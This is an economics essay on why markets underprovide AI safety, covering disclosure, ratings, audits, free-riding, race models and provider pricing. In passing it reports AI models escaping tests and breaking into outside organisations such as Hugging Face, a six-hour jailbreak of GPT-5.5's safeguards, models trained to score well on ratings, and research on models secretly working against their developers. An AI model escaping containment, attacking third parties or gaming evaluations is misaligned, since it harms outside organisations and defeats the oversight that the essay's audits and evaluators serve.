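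Even complete and honest disclosure can fail if buyers don't understand it. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) built a mathematical model of this in *AI as a Credence Good*. Two firms each choose between a basic AI model and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to develop and run. A firm with the reliable model can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it, and the others see a slower product and no reason to pay more for it.

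Let v be the value to each user of having fewer errors, ℓ the nuisance of slower answers, and λ the share of users who understand the certificate. Averaged over all users, the reliable model seems better by

Δ = λv − ℓ

while its real advantage to each user is v − ℓ. Suppose the firms share a million users, fewer errors are worth $10 a month to each, and the slowness costs each user $1. The reliable model also costs $2 more per user to run, so each user who switches to it creates $7 a month in value.

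If 30% of users understand the certificate, the reliable model seems better by only $2, which just covers its extra running cost. The firm offering it would keep half the market but earn nothing towards the cost of developing it, even though half a million people using it would create $3.5 million a month in value. If development cost the equivalent of $2 million a month, the investment would benefit society but lose the firm money. If 90% of users understood the certificate, the reliable model would seem better by $8, and the firm could charge more and win customers from its rival.

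Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Both firms sell the basic model, even though there would be a net gain overall if one of them upgraded. In Akerlof's used-car market, sellers withdraw good cars that already exist, but here neither firm builds the better product. The trap doesn't depend on anyone withholding information, because the certificate is honest and public.

The argument is theoretical and may be too pessimistic about business customers, because it relies on the assumptions that each firm charges everyone the same price and that users' reactions to the certificate can be averaged. A provider that negotiates separately with hospitals, whose experts can read a technical report, might earn enough from them to pay for the better model. The assumptions seem fairly realistic for ordinary subscribers.

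Making certificates easier to understand would raise λ, and making them cheaper would encourage firms to buy more. A government could instead ban the basic model. In the example, that would be worthwhile if development cost each firm less than $3.5 million a month. But a ban would hurt people who want a fast, cheap model for work they can easily check. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour minimum standards for uses such as medicine, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

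### Ratings

Buyers who cannot observe safety themselves can rely partly on ratings. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which displaying restaurant hygiene grades prominently improved hygiene and led diners to choose cleaner restaurants. Public report cards on health care, however, gave providers a reason to prefer patients who would improve their scores. AI developers could similarly train a model to do well on the tests that count towards its rating.

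The best-known rating of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For its July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

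This gives buyers something they could hardly produce for themselves, but it falls well short of a hygiene grade, which is based on an inspection of the kitchen. The index's reviewers relied mainly on public documents and on a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

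Even a careful rating can miss incidents that the developer itself hasn't discovered yet. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer edition on 3 June. By then, at least one Anthropic model had broken out of a test and into an outside organisation, but Anthropic didn't discover this until after the Hugging Face attack in July, so the reviewers couldn't consider it when they graded the company.

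The index is also a poor guide to what an individual customer should pay. It covers matters such as military contracts and lobbying, which are important to society but do little to help a bank judge whether a chatbot will leak the bank's files. Tests of particular models would be more useful to the bank. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes one such project, which found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with models that anyone can download doing worst.

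In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that we can learn much from test results about a model's behavior outside the specific settings of the test. A model that behaves well in tests and badly in use resembles the high-scoring lemons in Erlei's experiment. Outside evaluators may also test a version other than the finished product. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a method that bypassed the model's safeguards for every kind of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Buyers therefore had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the problem was fixed.

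### Certificates and audits

An auditor can see internal records that a company won't publish, so an audit could reassure buyers without revealing trade secrets or helping attackers. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) stress this advantage in *AI Governance through Markets*. They expect audits to help investors and corporate buyers as well, and insurers might use similar information to set premiums. Tomei et al. don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

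Outside inspection has worked for other dangerous technologies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now certify cars and medical devices. But boiler inspectors had a fairly clear idea of what to look for, and because the association also insured the boilers, it stood to lose money if its inspectors missed a fault.

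In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, an auditor will check each year whether the developer has complied with the act and has adequate internal controls for doing so. The auditor will not certify that a model is safe, so a developer could follow a weak published safety plan exactly and still pass.

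Buyers may not learn much from the reports either. Developers must keep the full versions while they offer a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted copy (DLA Piper, 2026). Under the comparable laws in California and New York, developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

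In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. There is no deadline for completing an audit, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so the auditors may start work before there is an agreed standard to check against. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both pass and a buyer still couldn't tell which had the safer models.

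### Who pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to go easy on the developer.

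The accord also lets the companies hire their own assessors, which can create conflicts of interest. In its first arrangement, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture to work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

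Such ties could bias an assessor's judgement. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. Koivula and Tlaie say that research on financial auditing has found this bias more generally. Many AI assessors are small organisations, for which losing one large client could be a disaster.

Akerlof's example can show how a lenient auditor weakens the signal. Suppose 40% of models are safe, too few to keep safe models on the market without audits. An auditor passes every safe model but also 60% of the unsafe ones. Of every 100 models, 40 safe and 36 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 53% chance of being safe. Buyers who know this will pay up to $31.47 for it, which keeps safe models on sale but leaves only $1.47 to pay for the audit. A stricter auditor that passed only 10%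 of unsafe models would raise the price to $37.65 and leave $7.65 for the audit.

Even a mediocre audit can therefore be useful if buyers know how mediocre it is. If they think the lenient auditor is strict, they will pay $37.65 for models, nearly half of which are unsafe. Developers of unsafe models would then seek out the lenient auditor. A strict auditor would appeal to developers of safe models only if buyers could tell which auditors are strict, which is difficult because an auditor's work is hard for outsiders to judge.

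In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four established specialist organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. These organisations have reputations to protect, and OpenAI has promised public reports. But each is studying different questions at a single company, so their work may make OpenAI's models safer without helping buyers compare them with Google's.

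In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said the problem was partly money and evaluators needed a viable business model. Buyers alone are unlikely to support one. An audit report is useful to every customer of the audited company, so each customer has a reason to let somebody else pay for it.

### Harm that informed buyers would still ignore

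If all this worked and every buyer knew exactly how safe each model was, the market in Akerlof's example would recover, because the safe model is worth $18 more to buyers and costs only $10 more to supply. But suppose a safeguard costs $6 a month per customer, is worth $2 to the customer and spares other people $15 in harm. It would still go unsold, although its benefits exceed its cost by $11.

Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens that might have had faulty brakes. A driver who knew about the fault would have had good reason to get it fixed, but brake failure also endangers pedestrians, who had no say in which car the driver bought. Some AI products put most of the risk on people who aren't customers. When a court buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, a biased prediction harms the defendant much more than the court.

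Better information could even reduce demand for some safeguards. A bank might pay for a cyberattack filter on an AI model because it assumes the filter protects its own systems. If an audit showed that the filter mainly protected other companies and sometimes blocked the bank's own programmers, the bank might look for a model without it.

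## Why each developer leaves safety work to the others

A bank has little reason to pay for a filter that protects strangers, but AI developers have more to lose. A catastrophe caused by one company's model could ruin them all. Even a lesser accident could expose the whole industry to lawsuits and new rules, and make its customers nervous. Developers therefore have their own reasons to want safety research, but each would prefer that another developer pay for it.

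### Free-riding in numbers

Suppose five developers can each fund safety research, and all of them can use the results. If they spend a total of S million dollars, each developer gains v ln S, where v is $100 million and ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of S is then worth about $69 million to each developer, so each extra dollar achieves less as the total grows. People outside the industry gain e ln S, where e is $4 billion. Nobody has measured v or e, so these values are invented and only the pattern matters.

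An extra dollar of research brings each developer v/S dollars. When total spending is $50 million, whoever spends the next dollar gets $2 back. At $100 million they get exactly $1 back, and at $200 million only 50 cents. Developer i chooses its own spending, sᵢ, to make v ln S − sᵢ as large as possible, which means spending until

v/S = 1, so S = v = $100 million

Each of the five developers wants total safety spending to reach $100 million and doesn't care who pays. They might spend $20 million each, but if four of them already spend $25 million each, the fifth does best by spending nothing. If one developer raises its budget from $20 million to $60 million, the other four can cut their combined spending from $80 million to $40 million, which leaves the total unchanged.

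If the five could sign a binding agreement, they would count the benefit to all of them, 5v/S per dollar, and spend $500 million in total. Each would pay $80 million more than before and gain about $161 million in safety, so all five would want to sign. But each would also be tempted to cheat, because a developer that signed and then paid nothing would save $100 million and lose only about $22 million in safety.

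The agreement would still ignore everyone else. Counting the public's benefit as well gives

(5v + e)/S = 1, so S = 5v + e = $4.5 billion

At the $500 million that the developers would agree on, the next dollar would still bring the public $8.

The two spending gaps in the example need different remedies. Developers could close the first gap, between $100 million and $500 million, if they could trust one another to pay. Closing the second, between $500 million and $4.5 billion, would cost another $4 billion and bring the developers only about $1.1 billion, so they would not agree among themselves to do it. It would bring the public about $8.8 billion, which makes it worth doing if somebody else pays or the law requires it.

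A merger would have the same limitation. The merged company would have all five developers' stake in safety, so it would spend $500 million without needing to negotiate, but the public would still want nine times that amount.

Developers don't all have the same stake. If one gained 150 ln S and the others 100 ln S, the first would spend $150 million and the others would spend nothing. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group in which some members gain enough to provide a public good whatever the rest do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to countries, suggesting that a great power might set and enforce AI safety standards for its own benefit and make other countries safer too. But they warn that great powers acting separately could also make the race between them worse.

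### Total effort, best effort and the weakest developer

The example assumes that only total spending matters, not who spends it. That is roughly true of climate change, where a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but not of all safety work.

In his book *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how countries' efforts combine. One country could deflect an asteroid on everyone's behalf, so asteroid defence depends on the best single effort. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest effort, because the disease can spread again from the last country that still has it. AI Impacts (2016) applied this scheme to superintelligent AI, assuming that governments would build it. Blomquist and colleagues later applied three of the categories to AI safety more generally. The categories also work for companies, and applying them changes the answers in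 the example considerably.

| Safety depends on | Developers acting alone | Developers acting jointly | Counting the public too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $100 million in total | $500 million in total | $4.5 billion in total |
| Best single effort | One spends $100 million | One spends $500 million | One spends $4.5 billion |
| Weakest developer | Any equal amount up to $100 million each | $100 million each | $900 million each |

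When only the best effort counts, five $20 million projects achieve no more than one of them would, so one developer should do the work and the others should help pay for it. AI Impacts classed the technical problem of making superintelligent AI safe as one where only the best effort counts. It expected governments to make a substantial attempt at the problem if they weren't racing one another, since solving it would be in some countries' own interest.

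That optimism holds only when the work costs less than it is worth to a single developer. If a method for detecting deception costs $80 million to develop and is worth $100 million to each of the five developers, any one of them would gain by paying for it alone. If it costs $300 million, none of them would, even though it is worth $500 million to the five together. Anthropic's testing tool Petri looks like an example of the cheaper kind, since Anthropic built it for its own models and then let everyone else use it.

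Free-riding disappears when safety depends on the weakest developer. Any developer that spends less than the others lowers its own safety along with theirs, so if each expects the others to spend $100 million, each will spend that much too. But if each expects the others to spend $5 million, none has a reason to spend more, because the extra money wouldn't improve safety.

One indifferent company can keep safety spending low at all five. Suppose the fifth developer gains only 10 ln S, perhaps because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. It will spend no more than $10 million, so the other four will stop there too. They would do better to pay for the fifth company's safety work. Even if they had to cover all of it, they would raise spending at each company to $80 million.

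Containing one developer's models during testing does little to protect against another developer's models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, better containment at Anthropic or Google would not have stopped them. Blomquist and colleagues recommend basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. They also recommend broad participation in setting standards, because developers could otherwise move their work to countries with looser rules.

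Most safety work combines research that developers can share with work that each must do on its own models. One company may discover a good method for catching deceptive models, and several others may improve it, but it will protect people from a particular model only if that model's developer uses it. Research funding helps with the discovery, but it doesn't make an unwilling company use the method.

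### Why developers publish research but do too little of it

Developers have a commercial reason to give some safety research away, because a rival's mistake can lose them business. If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can win the customer by showing that Claude can. But if ChatGPT does something alarming, Anthropic can't easily show that Claude wouldn't, because such failures are rare. The customer may then use less AI altogether, including Claude.

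Suppose an accident at any one of five developers costs each of them $200 million in lost sales. One of them invents a safeguard that cuts a developer's yearly chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. If it keeps the safeguard secret, it can expect to save $20 million a year. If it publishes the safeguard and all five adopt it, it can expect to save $100 million a year, because its rivals' accidents hurt it as much as its own.

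But the industry as a whole saves $500 million, and the inventor gets only a fifth of that, or $100 million. If the safeguard cost $150 million a year to develop and maintain, no developer would build it. Companies would therefore share their safety research readily but do too little of it.

The argument is weaker if customers blame only the company that had the accident. Its rivals would then gain customers, and each company would have a reason to keep its safeguards secret. Amodei has argued against seeing the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, pointing out that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Customers may still blame only the company involved.

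Customers can also easily see the results of some safety work. Someone who asks a chatbot an innocent question doesn't care whether it can't answer or won't, so a model that refuses fewer harmless requests seems more capable. A competitor can demonstrate the difference by asking both models the same question. Developers therefore have an ordinary commercial incentive to reduce these refusals and to keep the technique to themselves.

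Unlike work on refusals, research on whether agents deceive their developers or escape from tests usually gives customers nothing to compare, and the case for sharing it is much stronger. But some of this research also helps developers build more capable models. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which could improve oversight but also enable riskier applications. A developer may then want to keep such research secret for commercial reasons, safety reasons, or both. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that if everyone expects companies to publish their safety advances for free, companies may invest less in making them.

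Amodei is more hopeful about publication. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published methods and compete with it to look responsible. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

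If Amodei is right, safety work that customers never notice still helps a developer recruit talented researchers, because they care about it. The benefit is greatest for practices that job candidates can see and judge. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but he wrote this while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he had a strong reason to present its record favourably.

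### Competition over speed

Skimping on safety saves a developer money and may also save it time. Saving time is worse for cooperation, because a developer that slows down for safety helps its rivals get ahead. Barrett uses a separate category, mutual restraint, for goods that countries provide by not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. Restraint needs no financing, but it is difficult to enforce. AI Impacts concluded that countries developing superintelligent AI would need mutual restraint to avoid a dangerous race.

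Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call doom but slows the firm down. Doom would harm every firm, including any that stayed out of the race.

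In their model, more firms make the race more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the industry goes faster and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

Firms may also keep racing when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose five equally matched firms are racing for a prize of $100 billion, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each firm the equivalent of $200 billion. A firm that stays in the race has a 14% chance of winning without a catastrophe, worth $14 billion, and an expected loss of $60 billion from catastrophe, for a total of −$46 billion. If it quit and the other four carried on, it would expect to lose $50 billion even if its departure cut the chance of catastrophe to 25%. Every firm therefore stays in, although all five would be better off if they all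 quit.

These figures are invented too, but the reasoning is Dziuda's. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, she said firms keep racing because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens above a certain number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from reaching AGI.

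A firm also has more reason to move money from safety to speed when winning is worth more. Suppose that moving part of its budget this way raises its chance of winning by one percentage point and the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a point. If winning is worth $10 billion and the firm would count a catastrophe as a $50 billion loss, the move brings an expected gain of $100 million and an expected loss of $50 million, so the firm makes it. If winning were worth only $4 billion, the expected gain would be $40 million, and the firm would leave the money in safety.

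A richer market doesn't always make firms more reckless, because the temptation to take risks can come from the advantage of being ahead. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a catastrophe costs a firm its future profits. A firm deciding whether to move ahead of a rival that has stopped therefore compares the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits with the risk of catastrophe. If another month of development would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk, the firm goes on. It would make the same choice if the whole market doubled in size, because it would have twice as much to gain and twice as much to lose.

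The 2026 race model has several limits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that it builds on a static game, in which firms can't watch one another and respond over time. It also assumes that firms see enormous value in being first, whereas today several AI companies sell similar models to many of the same customers. And the trade-off between speed and safety is weaker when the same research improves both.

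Even the effect of the number of firms is open to dispute. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, found that extra competitors made each player less reckless. The danger came from having at least two players, and the most reckless one set the pace for all. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, suggests one way both kinds of result could hold. If every new lab adds its own risk, each lab may slow down as others join while the total risk still rises.

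Gan also tries to estimate how much competition speeds up development. His model follows three labs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when the labs race, and 69 months when they follow a common rule, chosen for their joint benefit, on how much computing power to devote to capability research. In the model, the rule also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

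In Gan's model, spending more on safety without slowing down helps much less. The racing labs start by giving 5% of their computing power to safety research, and making all of them give 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%. Safety knowledge builds up over time in the model, and a fast race leaves little time for that.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He treats 75% as the top of a range, and these probabilities aren't forecasts. He then asks why labs would race so fast when, at that speed, one more month of delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points.

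Each lab leaves safety work to the others partly because of an externality, since it counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and partly because of the contest for the commercial prize. Gan's estimate of how much the contest matters depends on which of the two causes he removes first. Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so his figures aren't evidence that real competition is that strong.

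Like the $500 million agreement, his common rule doesn't account for most of the public. It maximises what the labs get, but leaves out their customers' gains and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the labs. The public might want an even slower pace, or a faster one if the benefits of AI are large enough.

### Can one developer slow the others down?

In the example with the research budgets, one developer's generosity let the others spend less. The race models are a little more encouraging. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals have less reason to hurry and may slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down only partly, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

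Whether a developer leaves safety work to others depends largely on whether it can see what its rivals are doing. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange and study when two firms in that position would stop.

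Their answer begins with the last firm still racing. Suppose the technology reaches a point where the danger outweighs the profit from pulling further ahead of a rival that has stopped. The remaining firm would then stop too. Its rival can predict this, so it can stop first without fear of falling behind. As long as each firm sees at once when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, neither goes past that point.

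The reasoning fails if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival finds out and follows, so each may decide to race forever. The reasoning also fails if each firm suspects that the other would never stop. With too little trust, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can even do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

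*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers a similar race in which safety research also advances, and disaster becomes possible only when capability gets ahead of it. Firms can still end up racing each other even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can advance capability.

Gan suggests that labs would slow down if they immediately published everything they learned about making models more capable. No lab could get ahead, and each would face the full danger of its own discoveries because all the labs would be using them. In practice, companies keep some research private and publish the rest late, and publishing everything would also give their findings to foreign rivals.

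### How the developers behaved in 2026

Anthropic once made the kind of commitment that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues recommend. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, committed the company to pause if those safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with nonbinding goals. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the new policy also warns that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry.

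This is what one would expect from a company that thinks its restraint would mostly benefit less careful rivals. The old commitment was never very firm, and rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a promise that the company that made it can rewrite. So this case doesn't show that commitments are useless.

Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei said the limits on pace needed coordination across the industry, some forms of which would face legal obstacles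 without government support.

The evaluators could help with the problem Fudenberg and Koh describe, since Amodei wants them to check whether companies keep their promises. Hosting them also costs a company much less than falling behind its competitors. Anthropic was therefore willing to host evaluators on its own, but wanted other developers to join it in pacing development. In its October 2026 share prospectus, it again said that pacing had to be industry-wide.

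Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence by itself. But the same article reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. It also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind. Anthropic therefore has good reason to worry about delays, even though not all of its customers would leave if a new model came four months late.

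Anthropic also told investors that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. So it sees risks in going too fast as well as too slowly. Anthropic and its investors would bear almost all the harm from going too slowly, but much of the harm from going too fast would fall on other people.

The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. Each may want to slow down but be unable to do so alone, as in the race models. Or they may find it convenient to support a rule that doesn't exist yet and so requires nothing of them. Bueno de Mesquita says public spirit needn't be the only motive for seeking industry-wide rules, since a rule that binds everyone also relieves each firm of pressure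 to sacrifice safety.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that same month is better evidence, because the company held back a finished model that it could have sold. It did so because of how the model had behaved in tests, even though no agreement prevented its rivals from releasing theirs. This contradicts any theory in which developers never bear such costs alone.

Free-riding theory doesn't go that far, however. In the invented example, each developer still cares about its own $100 million stake, and OpenAI's stake was probably larger than usual. Its models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and another incident like that would have been very damaging. Some of the new model's faults would also have bothered paying customers. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

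OpenAI also gave up only the release. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, distinguished release from research when he endorsed Amodei's proposal. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a model protects people from what its users might do with it, but it wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke in.

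## Whether customers' payments for safety reach the model provider

A developer that can't rely on its rivals to share the cost of safety work may still recover some of it from business customers. For example, a travel agency whose AI chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking may lose customers or pay a penalty, so it has a reason to pay more for an AI that makes fewer such mistakes. Tsoy, who gives this example, built a mathematical model to find out whether such payments give the provider enough reason to invest in safety.

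### The order of moves

The model has one AI provider and several competing firms that buy access to its AI. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own uses, perhaps with its own private data. Finally, the firms compete for customers.

A firm negotiating its fee already knows how safe the AI is and how much more training it will need. The provider anticipates these negotiations when it decides how much training to do.

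Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the provider nothing directly, because the firms bear the reputational damage and pay any penalties. The provider still gains from safety, since a safer AI saves each firm money and the firm passes on part of the saving in a higher fee. The provider's share depends on its bargaining power, φ, which lies between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, the provider gets half of what a firm gains from using the AI.

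### Why the provider does too little

Suppose eight travel agencies use the same AI, and a unit of safety training costs $100,000 whoever does it. A unit that an agency does itself counts in full, because it uses data that fit the agency's business. The provider's training fits less well, so n units of it are worth only n^ρ of an agency's own, where ρ is the transfer exponent. If ρ is 0.5, four of the provider's units are worth two of an agency's, and 16 are worth four. But the provider's units benefit all eight agencies at once. The basic AI counts as the provider's first unit, so reaching four units costs the provider $300,000.

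Suppose also that each agency wants the equivalent of six units in its chatbot, because any more would cost more than the accidents it prevented. If the provider went from four units to 16, it would spend another $1.2 million. Each agency could then do two fewer units itself, saving the eight of them $1.6 million. Together, the provider and the agencies would be $400,000 better off. But the provider could raise each agency's fee by only $100,000, or $800,000 in total. It would lose $400,000, so it stops at four units.

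In general, with m firms, a cost per unit of λₚ for the provider and λ for a firm, and a fixed subscription fee, the provider chooses

n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

as long as the firms also do some training. The level that would maximise the combined profits of the provider and the firms leaves out φ, because it counts the whole saving:

n_best = (mρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

In the example, these come to (8 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 4 and (8 × 0.5)² = 16. Dividing the first formula by the second gives

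n/n_best = φ^(1/(1−ρ)) = 0.5² = 0.25

A provider with half the bargaining power collects half of what the training saves the firms, so it stops when the next unit would save them twice what it costs. Each extra unit saves the firms less than the one before, and with ρ = 0.5 the provider reaches that point at a quarter of the best amount of training. With 80% of the bargaining power, it would do 64% of the best amount.

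The result is worse if the provider charges by the token, as OpenAI does. A fixed fee doesn't affect how many bookings an agency wants to sell, but a charge per token makes each booking more expensive to handle, so the agency sells less and loses business to its rivals. If the eight agencies offer moderately similar services (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's formulas, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), each dollar the provider collects from an agency reduces that agency's profit by about $1.21. The provider can therefore collect less, and its training falls to about 17% of the best amount.

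### Why the firms may do too much

In the example, the agencies' chatbots end up equally safe even if the provider does only a quarter of the best amount of training, because the agencies make up the difference. Each agency brings its chatbot up to six units of safety, adding four itself if the provider stops at four units of training, or two if the provider does 16. The provider's shortfall raises the total bill from $3.1 million to $3.5 million, because eight agencies pay separately for work that the provider could have done once.

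More training by the provider makes the chatbots safer only once its total training is worth more than the six units the agencies want. At that point, the agencies stop training altogether. The provider may train this much when there are many agencies, since more training lets it raise the fee it charges each one. It may then even invest more than is best for the industry's profits, because an agency that refused the AI would have to compete against rivals that had it, and the provider can charge the agency for sparing it that disadvantage.

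Competition can also push the firms to invest too much. Suppose an agency can spend $60,000 on training that brings in $100,000 of additional profit before the cost of the training, but its rivals lose $70,000 in profit as a result. The agency gains $40,000 after paying for the training, while the industry as a whole loses $30,000. With the eight agencies above, a small cut in one agency's costs raises its own profit about 3.3 times as much as it raises the whole industry's.

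A level of training that is too high for the industry may be fine for travellers, who benefit when the agencies' costs fall. Counting that benefit raises the best level of training. Competition also has an opposite effect, because it reduces profits and leaves each firm with less to gain from making its service cheaper and safer.

### Why the firms don't pay the difference

The agencies could pay the provider to do more. If it went from four units to 16, each agency would save $200,000 on training and pay $100,000 more in fees. If each of the eight agencies then gave the provider another $75,000, the $600,000 total would cover the provider's $400,000 loss and leave it with $200,000, and each agency would still be $25,000 ahead.

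But no agency would pay the $400,000 alone to gain $100,000, and each would be tempted to let the other seven pay, since their payments would be enough.

The fee negotiations don't solve this problem. The provider negotiates with one firm at a time, after it has paid for training, so the agencies can't offer more money in return for a safer AI. To do that, they would need to sign a joint contract before training began.

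### What rules and subsidies would change

Tsoy also considers minimum standards, fines and subsidies. The table shows the formulas' results for the eight agencies, assuming doubling the training halves avoidable accidents. The provider's units include the basic AI, and the bill includes any part the government pays.

| Policy | Provider's units | Each agency's units | Safety of each chatbot | Total training bill |
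|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 6 | $3.5 million |
| Chatbots must reach 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | $4.3 million |
| Provider must reach 16 | 16 | 2 | 6 | $3.1 million |
| Fines double the cost of avoidable accidents | 4 | 6.5 | 8.5 | $5.5 million |
| Subsidy pays half the agencies' training costs | 1 | 7.5 | 8.5 | $6.0 million |
| Subsidy pays half the provider's training costs | 16 | 2 | 6 | $3.1 million |

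A safety standard for the finished chatbots makes them safer, and a standard for the provider lowers the cost of reaching that level of safety. Together, the two standards would bring every chatbot to seven units of safety for $3.9 million. But firms may give up on AI if the standard for their products is too strict, and the provider may leave the market if its own standard is too strict.

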